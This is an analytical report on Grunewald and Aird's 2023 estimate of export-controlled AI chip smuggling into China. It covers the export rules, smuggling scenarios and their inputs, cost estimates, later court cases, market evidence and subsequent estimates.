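# Grunewald and Aird's 2023 estimate of AI chip smuggling into China

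## The report's question, the 2022 chip controls and the smuggling precedents

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that actors linked to the Chinese state could smuggle about 5,500 export-controlled AI chips into China in 2025, if they tried to do it at scale and the United States took no new countermeasures. Their 95% confidence interval was 150 to 200,000 chips, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about one in five.

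Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird published the report on 4 October 2023 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Grunewald did most of the research and writing. An AI chip here is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 or H100, and it is "controlled" if US rules restrict its export to China. The confidence interval is based on judgement rather than a sample, and gives the range in which Grunewald and Aird were 95% confident that the true value lay, given their assumptions.

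Grunewald and Aird estimated how many chips would get through if people connected to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including people the state merely tolerated, attempted large-scale smuggling while US enforcement agencies kept roughly the resources they had. They did not predict that China would make such an attempt. If they had assumed new countermeasures, the lower estimate would have made those countermeasures look unnecessary. Later estimates of actual smuggling are higher. Grunewald and a co-author, Tim Fist, put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) for all years through 2025.

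### The controls of October 2022

The US government began by restricting sales of AI chips to China and Russia by two chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that any export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia would need a licence, effective immediately, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers and enforces export controls, issued a general rule. BIS (2022) argued in the rule that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its citizens. It would review most licence applications under a presumption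 of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

A chip falls under the rule only if it reaches both of two thresholds:

- **Interconnect speed**, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.
- **Computing performance.** The rule takes the number of operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches it exactly, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

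The A100 and the H100 meet both tests, although the A100's interconnect rate of 600 gigabytes per second is exactly at the threshold. Nvidia could therefore comply by lowering only the interconnect rate. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and it later released the H800, with roughly half the H100's rate, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Nvidia left the chips otherwise unchanged. The rule also covers chips that a user could reprogram to reach the threshold, but an Nvidia spokesperson quoted by The Express Tribune said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Slow interconnect hurts most when thousands of chips train one model together, but buyers seem to have found the loss tolerable even there, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were all using the H800 by the time of Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for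 export to China as H800*.

The licence requirement also depended on the destination. Nvidia could ship an H100 to a distributor in Singapore or Vietnam without a licence, but anyone who then sent the chip on to China without one broke US law. This second shipment counts as a reexport, the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Large-scale smuggling would therefore most likely run through third countries, where smugglers could buy the chips legally.

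### What counts as smuggling, and how much counts as a lot

Grunewald and Aird count only chips that physically cross the border into China, which in their usage includes Hong Kong and Macao but not Taiwan. Under the rules of the time, Alibaba could legally have filled a data centre in Indonesia with H100s and trained models on them from China, but those chips would not count. The estimate also excludes capacity rented from Western cloud companies. A low figure for smuggling is therefore compatible with Chinese companies having a great deal of access to American computing power by other means. Chips inside servers do count, and Grunewald and Aird expected most smuggled chips to travel that way because a server is ready to use on arrival.

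Grunewald and Aird call smuggling large-scale when it exceeds 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, which in 2023 meant the A100 and the H100. They admit that this threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but they give reasons for it. One outside estimate held that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. The AI company Inflection was planning a cluster of 22,000 H100s, and Meta had begun building one with 16,000 A100s. They thought 25,000 chips a year should be enough to keep at least one Chinese AI laboratory at the frontier for the next five years or so.

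The threshold of 25,000 smuggled chips is small next to China's legal purchases. Grunewald and Aird estimated that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had just ordered about 500,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 and 2024, though they allowed that the number might be as low as 200,000. Smuggling 25,000 chips would not have greatly increased China's total supply, but it would have given one organisation the means to train a leading model on hardware that the controls were supposed to deny it. The threshold also becomes outdated, because each generation of models takes more computing power to train than the last. Grunewald and Aird acknowledged this and answered that smuggling could grow along with global chip production.

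### Precedents from other goods

Two of the precedents that Grunewald and Aird collected involve other kinds of chips. Between 2008 and 2014, a smuggling network moved more than $65 million worth of sensitive chips from the United States to companies linked to the Russian military. In 2022, despite sanctions, sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China supplied Russia with about $570 million worth of US chips. Like AI chips, these chips are compact, valuable, and important to a military. At $35,000 each, which Grunewald and Aird give as a typical price for an H100, the network's total trade was worth fewer than 2,000 H100s, and the 2022 trade about 16,000.

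But the comparison makes smuggling AI chips look easier than it is. Ordinary chips have many suppliers, so a buyer turned away by one can try another. In 2023 Nvidia was the only company selling cutting-edge AI chips, so its vetting could stop a buyer who had no other chipmaker to try. It decided which customers got large orders even when they bought through a server maker such as Supermicro, which builds Nvidia's chips into its own machines.

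Iran and North Korea offer a precedent for state-backed smuggling. Both built their nuclear programmes by smuggling in dual-use goods, meaning goods with civilian as well as military uses, in violation of export controls and United Nations sanctions. A government that thinks its security is at stake may support chip smugglers for the same reason. Chips such as H100s are physically easier to smuggle than radioactive material, which can injure the person carrying it and be detected by sensors at a border. Grunewald and Aird point out that much nuclear smuggling involved tools and equipment that were not radioactive either, so this difference is smaller than it looks. But the most advanced AI chips are harder to obtain, because they have fewer suppliers and a less dispersed supply chain than nuclear material, and their designers were all American.

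The Black Sea region has also had an active trade in ingredients for dirty bombs, with multiple arrests for smuggling caesium-137 and uranium in the decade before 2017. The arrests show that people kept trying, but because they count only failed attempts, we can infer very little from them about how much got past the police.

Grunewald and Aird cite estimates of $426 billion to $652 billion a year for drug trafficking worldwide and $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for the illegal trade in small arms and light weapons, which they convert into 12 to 19 million H100s and 50,000 to 100,000 H100s respectively. The conversion is useful mainly for showing scale, because drug smugglers don't depend on a single manufacturer for their product. The drug trade is more informative about transport. About a third of the cocaine that leaves South America travels on commercial ships, even though drugs have a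 scent and an inspector who opens the right box will usually recognise them. An officer who opens a box of AI chips may well be unable to tell a controlled model from an uncontrolled one. This suggests that buying the chips would be harder than moving them.

All of these are cases in which goods got through or smugglers kept trying, so they cannot show how often smuggling succeeds. They do make it hard to believe that export controls alone will keep a determined state from getting goods it badly wants, but they do not show how many AI chips such a state could get. Grunewald and Aird instead based their 2025 figure on assumptions about how many companies smugglers could set up abroad and how many chips each could buy.

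### Enforcement before the report

The answer also depends on enforcement. As far as Grunewald and Aird could tell when they wrote, no US enforcement effort specifically targeted AI chip smuggling. BIS had about 550 full-time staff, some 240 of them in enforcement, to cover every kind of good it controlled. Its budget had stagnated in real terms, and the war in Ukraine occupied many of its staff. Nine export control officers worked abroad. The one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, so one officer was responsible for six of the ten countries that Grunewald and Aird considered the most likely smuggling routes.

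In 2021 these officers carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 49 countries. An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to establish that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. About nine in ten took place after shipment. In the same year BIS obtained convictions of 50 people and companies, compared with 30 to 40 in most of the preceding years. The sentences totaled 93 years in prison and about $2.8 million in criminal fines, roughly the price of 80 H100s. BIS also levied $9.7 million in administrative penalties. These figures cover enforcement in general, before the chip controls existed, so they measure its scale and not its effectiveness against chip smugglers.

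Foreign governments can slow enforcement. Under a 2004 agreement, China's commerce ministry was supposed to schedule a check within 60 days of an American request. Between 2005 and 2007, only 35% of the visits took place in time, according to a history of US export policy that Grunewald and Aird quote. They were unsure whether other countries caused similar delays in 2023. Shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, also hinder enforcement because investigators may need years to uncover one and its owners can register a replacement in days.

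Grunewald and Aird guessed there was a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow first reaching 25,000 chips. They gave two reasons, both of which they called weak: news of smuggling tends to leak to reporters, and the US government has classified intelligence. Even if BIS did become suspicious within that year, the first 25,000 chips would already be in China, and BIS would still have to investigate.

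### What was visible in 2023

The market that reporters found in 2023 was small. In June, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China for the Reuters article *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*. The vendors said they could easily get A100s in small numbers. Two in Shenzhen's electronics district asked $20,000 per chip, double the usual price. A Hong Kong start-up looking for two to four cards was quoted about $19,150 each, with no warranty or support. Vendors mainly bought surplus stock that reached the market after large shipments to big American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Their customers were mostly app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers, although one vendor also mentioned Chinese local authorities. Only one of the ten could supply the newer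 H100. Ye and colleagues could not estimate the total volume.

An A100 on sale in a Shenzhen shop is weak evidence of smuggling, because China imported the model legally until 2022. Grunewald and Aird found estimates of 40,000 to 200,000 A100s in the country in May 2023, most of them bought before the controls. Nvidia never sold the H100 in China legally, so a video that appeared on the Chinese platform Bilibili in June 2023 and seemed to show someone with four H100s is better evidence, though it documents only those four chips.

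From this material, Grunewald and Aird estimated that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 5,000. The upper end is 200 times the lower, which reflects how little of the smuggling could be counted. Besides the reporters' evidence, they had an economic reason for a low figure, since Chinese companies could openly buy A800s and H800s, which did not perform much worse than the originals. They attributed most of the existing smuggling to a general shortage and guessed that it would almost disappear if Nvidia could make enough of the legal versions.

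Grunewald and Aird did not expect that to last, mainly for two reasons. First, the thresholds were fixed while the price-performance of machine-learning chips was doubling about every two years. Any version made for China would still have to stay within the 2022 interconnect limit, so the legal product would fall further behind with each generation. They thought Chinese manufacturers would probably stay at least a generation behind in cost-effectiveness for the next decade and could not close the gap. Second, as AI systems became more capable and useful, Chinese buyers might pay more for the best chips and accept more risk to get them.

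Other factors could reduce smuggling. China's economy was slowing, which could squeeze budgets, and companies that could rent good chips abroad had less need to own smuggled ones, though a cloud provider can cut off a customer suddenly. Grunewald and Aird were least sure about politics inside the Chinese party-state, which they left out of the analysis. They also noted that BIS could widen the gap at any time by tightening its thresholds. Two weeks after they published, Fortune (2023) reported that the Biden administration also wanted to stop sales of the adapted chips, the legal supply that they thought was keeping smuggling small.

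## How the report estimated routes and quantities

Grunewald and Aird had no data on how many AI chips each country imported, and they found little public information about how Nvidia vetted its customers. They instead interviewed export enforcement experts, someone who used to work for an AI chipmaker, and someone who had helped to place a large order with Nvidia. They also gathered public figures on electronics trade, ports, airports, data centres and AI investment. They used this material to judge which countries smugglers would most likely go through, and then to estimate how many chips two kinds of smuggling operation could obtain. Most of the numbers in the second step are their own guesses.

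### Which countries smugglers would use

Smugglers could look for used or surplus chips, steal chips, or order new ones. Grunewald and Aird thought that only new orders could supply large numbers, because companies tend to keep their chips while they are near the cutting edge, and theft is risky and hard to scale. They counted more than 25,000 Nvidia chips a year as large-scale smuggling, and thought it 80% likely that anyone seeking that many would have to buy modest quantities from each of many distributors or buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker.

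Smugglers' orders have to look normal, because Nvidia might look more closely or alert BIS if tiny companies in Laos suddenly ordered H100s. Grunewald and Aird therefore treated expected demand for AI chips as the best sign of where smugglers could buy. They judged demand by a country's electronics imports, private investment in AI, data centres, and number of distributors that worked with Nvidia or AMD. They gave less weight to weak rule of law, a government that favoured China or was neutral between China and the West, and a large Chinese-speaking population, which would make it easier for Chinese-speaking smugglers to operate and recruit.

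For transport, Grunewald and Aird put the most weight on traffic through ports and cargo airports, since inspectors at a very busy port are less likely to pick out any one shipment. They put the second-most weight on electronics exports to China, because mislabelled AI chips stand out less among many similar goods. They could not get figures for mainland China, so they used exports to Hong Kong instead.

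A country made their list if smugglers could clearly either buy chips there or ship them from there to China, and could at least possibly do the other. Ten countries qualified. Six are in Southeast Asia (Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines), two are in the Gulf (the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia), and the others are Taiwan and India. Singapore and Kazakhstan show how the comparison worked:

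| | Singapore | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD distributors | 3 | 1 |
| Substantial share of Chinese speakers | Yes | No |
| Buying AI chips | Feasible | Not feasible |
| Major cargo airport | Yes | No |
| Major container port | Yes | No, landlocked |
| Shipping to China | Feasible | Feasible |

Smuggling chips out of Kazakhstan would be easy enough, because it borders China and, according to reports Grunewald and Aird cite, has corrupt border guards and a poorly run customs service. But the country's only distributor worked with AMD, not Nvidia, and a large order from Kazakhstan would attract attention. Singapore is governed far more strictly and ranked fifth in the world for low perceived corruption in 2022, but it has the second-busiest container port and a technology industry that could plausibly use the chips. Export enforcement experts told Grunewald and Aird that many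 smuggled goods already passed through Singapore.

Some of the other results show that the minor factors had little effect. Vietnam and India were on the list although people there viewed China unfavourably in a 2022 poll. Saudi Arabia was included despite having no listed distributors, probably because it had just ordered at least 3,000 H100s and planned to build its own language models. Grunewald and Aird described their feasibility ratings as "roughly guessed". They also assumed from the start that smugglers were unlikely to reexport through Western countries, so the comparison is not evidence that those routes were closed.

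### Scenario 1: shell companies buying from distributors

In Grunewald and Aird's first scenario, smugglers set up shell companies in several third countries, and each company places small orders with Nvidia's distributors. A shell company could pose as an AI start-up, a trading firm or a biotech company. Distributors' customers usually have little or no contact with Nvidia. The smugglers then relabel the chips as models not covered by export controls and export them to China, most likely by air.

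Grunewald and Aird used these inputs:

| Input | Central value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia distributors in the ten countries, 2023 | 21 | none given |
| Growth in distributors by 2025 | 1.7 times | 1 to 3 times |
| Chance that a distributor is supplying shell companies | 60% | none given |
| Shell companies buying from each distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 |
| Chips per shell company per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
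| Chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% |

Only the number of distributors is a count, taken from Nvidia's website. The 60% is based on Grunewald and Aird's conjecture that distributors would often sell small quantities to a company that looked legitimate and was on no US blacklist. They chose the figure of 100 chips because two people with industry experience had told them that distributors rarely hold large stocks. They set losses low, even though inspectors open roughly one shipping container in ten, because customs officers in these countries had no training in telling controlled chips from others.

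Multiplying the central values gives

21 × 1.7 × 0.60 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300 chips a year.

Grunewald and Aird report a median of 1,500 chips, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 190,000 and a 13% chance of more than 25,000. Their central inputs produce about four times that median, and they do not explain the difference.

The central values in the table match the medians of log-normal distributions, which are skewed distributions used for quantities that vary by multiples. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of its 95% interval. If the growth rate, the number of shell companies and the chips per company are independent and log-normal, the result should range from about 220 to 180,000 chips. The top of that range is close to the reported top, but the bottom is about twenty times the reported bottom. The chance of exceeding 25,000 chips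 would be about 21%, compared with the reported 13%.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the number of shell companies and the size of their orders. The estimates for each span a factor of about 100. Customs inspections barely affect the total. Even if smugglers lost 12% of their chips to inspections, the central calculation would still give about 5,700 chips.

Grunewald and Aird did not expect existing enforcement to reduce this kind of smuggling much. BIS had few investigators, each violation would be small, and smugglers could easily set up another company or switch distributors. BIS could require licences for exports to a whole country, but each country would account for only a small part of the smuggling. As they finished writing, news came out that the United States intended to extend the licence requirement to parts of the Middle East, reportedly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab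 Emirates. They thought this would reduce the scenario's total by perhaps 10%, which is consistent with the two countries together having 2 of the 21 distributors.

### Scenario 2: cloud companies as fronts

In the other scenario, smugglers use fewer companies and place much larger orders. They set up front companies, which, unlike shell companies, do some real business. Each is a small cloud provider that rents space in someone else's data centre and offers computing to customers. It orders servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keeps some running and sends the rest to China.

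Grunewald and Aird assumed that about two such companies would be operating at any time (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 14). Each would buy 8,000 chips a year (1,000 to 60,000) and divert 80% of them (40% to 99%), with the same 2% lost on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips a year.

Grunewald and Aird report 14,000 chips, with a 95% confidence interval of 900 to 210,000 and a 33% chance of more than 25,000. Rounding is enough to explain the gap here, because the geometric mean of 0.4 and 14 companies is about 2.4 rather than 2, and 2.4 companies would yield about 15,000 chips.

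The assumptions balance volume against the risk of discovery. An order for 8,000 chips would not have looked strange from a cloud company, since ByteDance had ordered 100,000 A100s and H800s in recent years, but an order large enough to make the news would be risky. A front company that diverted all its chips might be discovered because its data centre used little power or it lacked customers. Using more than about ten fronts might also draw scrutiny if they all declined Nvidia's help with installation or ran on the same code.

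An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years. One of their reviewers was less sure, saying smugglers might struggle to find competent executives willing to take part in a crime or ignore one. Grunewald and Aird doubted this would be much of an obstacle and left it out of the estimate. They were also unsure whether smugglers would choose this scenario over the first, since it could yield more chips but takes more planning and more money up front.

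Transporting the chips does not seem to limit either scenario. By Grunewald and Aird's figures, one Airbus A380 could carry about 550 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, or some 4,400 chips, before reaching its weight limit. That is a large part of a year's supply in their overall estimate.

### What smuggling would add to the price

If smuggling made each chip far more expensive, Chinese AI companies would gain less from it. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling through shell companies would add $4,700 to the cost of each chip, with a 95% confidence interval of $93 to $410,000. That is 47% of the $10,000 they gave as the usual price of an A100, or about 14% of the $35,000 price of an H100. For the cloud scenario, they estimated an added cost of $580 per chip (95% confidence interval $60 to $10,000), which is 5.7% of the A100 price and 1.6% of the H100 price. A cloud company costs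 more to run than a shell company, but the smugglers spread that cost over many more chips.

These figures cover wages, offices, administration and shipping, plus data-centre space and other hardware for the cloud companies. Grunewald and Aird assume that smugglers buy at normal prices and charge only enough to break even. Breaking even might suit an operation run by the Chinese state, but independent smugglers would want a profit, and Grunewald and Aird accept that these smugglers could charge far more. They don't list bribes among the costs, although they expect smugglers to pay them in some cases.

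Grunewald and Aird spent much less time on costs than on quantities, and their shell-company figure of $4,700 per chip is hard to reproduce. Their central estimates for staff and offices add up to roughly $1.5 million a year across the countries with distributors. Spread over 1,500 chips, that comes to about $1,000 each, well short of $4,700.

Black-market prices in 2023 were higher than either scenario would suggest. A Hong Kong start-up was offered an A100 for $19,150, which was 91% above the usual price, and the H100s in the Bilibili video reportedly cost $42,000 each, or 20% above the usual price. Grunewald and Aird attributed most of the increase to the general shortage. The A800's price supports this explanation, since the chip was sold legally but, according to one report, cost 140% more than normal.

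### The overall estimate of 5,500 chips

Grunewald and Aird reached their overall figure by starting from the two scenarios and adjusting for considerations that the calculations left out. The total could be higher if smugglers used more countries or ran both schemes at once, or if companies other than Nvidia sold chips worth smuggling by 2025. It could be lower because both scenarios were favourable to the smugglers, and each figure assumed that the scheme would get started, which Grunewald and Aird thought only more likely than not. They also had a general sense that smuggling chips in bulk "is harder in practice than it seems from afar".

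They settled on a 95% confidence interval of 150 to 200,000 chips and assumed a log-normal distribution. The rest follows from those choices. The median is

√(150 × 200,000) ≈ 5,500.

The upper end of the interval is about 1,300 times the lower, so one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 6.3. The 25,000 threshold is 4.6 times the median of 5,500, or 0.83 standard deviations above it. If the quantity is log-normal, it has about a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold. The distribution is so skewed that its mean is around 30,000, more than five times the median and above the threshold. Quoting only the median therefore gives too reassuring a picture.

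The upper end would have been about 4% of the 5 million cutting-edge chips that Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to make in 2025.

Grunewald and Aird assumed a deliberate, large-scale smuggling attempt, with networks running by 1 January 2025. They also assumed that the US would introduce no new countermeasures, though they allowed that BIS might move existing staff onto the problem. They said these conditions made the estimate higher than their unconditional best guess.

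Grunewald and Aird also assumed that chip supply would be closer to normal by 2025. In August 2023 buyers wanted far more Nvidia chips than they could get, so even a well-run smuggling network might have found little to buy. Nvidia reportedly planned to triple H100 production in 2024, to between 1.5 and 2 million, and high prices usually attract competitors. They acknowledged that demand might grow just as fast, which would make buying from distributors especially difficult.

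Grunewald and Aird knew of only one earlier estimate, in Fiona Pollack's unpublished April 2023 manuscript, *Export Control Enforcement and Evasion for High-End AI Chips*. Pollack worked from the top down, first estimating that Nvidia produced about 1.5 million A100s a year and then estimating what share might be diverted to China. Her central estimate was 50 chips a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 40,000. Grunewald and Aird calculated that her estimate implied about a 3% chance of more than 25,000 chips a year.

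Pollack's median is low because she thought there might be no smuggling at all. Reporters had since found A100s on sale in China, so Grunewald and Aird raised the lower end of her interval to 10 and reported a new median of 2,000 and a 4% chance of passing 25,000. A log-normal distribution with that interval does give a 4% chance, but its median would be about 630, so one of the revised figures seems to be wrong. Pollack also considered only the A100, which explains part of the gap between her estimate and theirs. Even so, the answer depended heavily on the method, as her much lower figures show.

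### Limitations and an alternative method

Three weeks after the report, Grunewald and Tim Fist summarised its estimate as thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. They wrote that the estimate "inevitably involves many subjective assessments" and that readers should take it mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 5,500 chips, and the evidence supports it better.

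Grunewald and Aird listed several limitations. They remained unsure how Nvidia and the server makers decided whom to supply, the market was changing quickly, and smugglers and investigators both keep their methods secret. They considered only routes through third countries, although a front company in the United States could also buy chips and ship them to China under a false label. They thought this route less promising for smugglers because American customs officers seemed more likely to catch the shipment, and BIS and the chipmakers could check a domestic buyer more easily.

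Grunewald and Aird also modelled only routes that pass through a single third country. A smuggler could instead buy chips in Europe, reexport them legally to Southeast Asia and smuggle them into China from there. Such routes would give smugglers many more than 21 distributors to try, so on this point the estimate may be too low. Grunewald and Aird said they had tried to allow for this in their overall figure but had not thought about it deeply.

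Harithas (2024) proposed a different approach centered on such routes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He argued that estimates should start from specific weaknesses in the supply chain and the tactics that exploit them. He objected to reasoning from historical cases, such as Russia's evasion of US chip controls after it invaded Ukraine, because what happened in one country or region may not apply to another.

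That objection applies to some of the precedents that Grunewald and Aird collected, including chips sold to Russia. It applies less to their numbers, which they too built up from the ways smugglers could buy chips. Harithas examined more of the journey, which he divided into purchase, customs, departure from port and passage through third countries. He identified eleven tactics and rated each one's chance of escaping detection. Shell and front companies scored medium to high, for instance, and people carrying chips across a border scored low. These ratings can show officials where to look, but converting them into a number of chips would require the same sort of guesses that Grunewald and Aird made about order sizes and success rates.

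Harithas concluded that evasion was probably more common than people suspected, and Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 suggests he was right. One of his main arguments, that the chance of evading the controls rises almost exponentially as smugglers combine tactics and add countries, is weaker. Extra steps make a shipment harder to trace, but each one also gives someone another chance to stop it. A shipment with a 90% chance of getting through each of four independent checks has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Harithas acknowledged that a single badly forged document could ruin the whole operation.

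## How the estimate compares with court cases, market evidence and later estimates

Smuggling into China seems to have far exceeded Grunewald and Aird's central estimate. They thought state-linked smugglers could obtain about 5,500 chips in 2025, while Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000, about 50 times as many. But nobody has counted the chips. Court cases show what particular people did, or what prosecutors allege they did, but only when someone noticed the smuggling. Listings and interviews in China show that sellers had chips, but don't show much about how many. The later estimates extrapolate from both the court cases and the market evidence.

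### Court cases and investigations

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to break export law: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered them by way of Taiwan, and the buyer had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, and the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when Fortune (2026) covered the charges that month.

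The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, so at the same average price $510 million would buy about 16,000. If the prosecutors are right, one scheme moved about three times as many chips in a few weeks as Grunewald and Aird estimated for all of 2025.

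Grunewald and Aird expected a front company to keep some working chips to pass an inspection. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas instead, first for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and later for the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded two brokers using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. A front company that can pass inspections this way can send nearly all its chips to China, so the 80% share that Grunewald and Aird assumed may have been too low.

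Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. In the same investigation, prosecutors charged two other men, Gong and Yuan, whom they accuse of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

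A smaller case involves Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never handled any real estate. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using it as a front, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The four allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and paid for them with some of the $3.89 million they received from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

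Other investigations have not led to US charges. Singaporean authorities arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting $390 million worth of servers, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that US and Singaporean officials have also been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, passed chips on to China.

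Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips largely because it reportedly imported more than Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites reporting that Megaspeed had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a chief executive living in Shanghai. It also mentions that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips might innocently explain part of the gap if Nvidia didn't count them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has an opaque chain of owners who may have ties to China, but this doesn't show that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

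C4ADS also searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, equivalent to fewer than 400 H100s at $35,000 each. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are far smaller than those in the Supermicro allegations, but C4ADS could count only chips that the records named, so its search would miss servers that smugglers had labeled as something else.

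### The market in China

In 2023, reporters had found Chinese vendors selling a few A100s at a time. A year later the market was much larger. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were selling banned chips online, and it contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One vendor told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Many of the chips were now H100s, which could not have been leftover legal stock, though the A100s might have been.

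Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 132 listings for H100s and H200s, 57 of them for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applied to all 132 listings, these averages give

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist's figure of about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024 comes from their search of public listings. It is weak evidence of quantity. Sellers may exaggerate, several may advertise the same chips, and Grunewald and Fist expected some of the listings to be fake. But the biggest buyers would probably negotiate directly, without using public listings. Grunewald and Fist treated the search mainly as proof that a market existed, which seems right.

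According to press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. Epoch AI, however, notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Markups on the known orders vary widely. One broker resold about $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, while another roughly doubled the price of a $50 million order. Such markups leave plenty of money for front companies and bribes. Grunewald and Fist estimated profits of about $140 million from only three reported cases, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

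The best-documented surge in smuggling came in 2025. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules and sold widely in China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned AI chips reached China between April and July. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of this. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20, and it is unclear whether demand for smuggled chips recovered.

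These sales may overlap with the Supermicro case. The alleged $510 million diversion took place in the same months, and the Financial Times often mentioned Supermicro servers. Adding the two amounts could therefore count some chips twice.

### Later estimates

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if there were a concerted effort to do so. Grunewald and Fist's later median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000. It was not conditional on a concerted effort, because they thought one was already under way.

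They again modelled two pathways, one with many small sellers and one with a few cloud companies. For the first, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in China, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric mean of each range gives about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor a year, so

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips.

The number of sellers was almost the same as in the 2023 estimate, where Grunewald and Aird's central inputs implied about 64 active shell companies, each buying 100 chips a year. Nearly all the increase came from the higher volume assumed for each seller, although a vendor in China is not the same as a shell company abroad and may buy through several of them.

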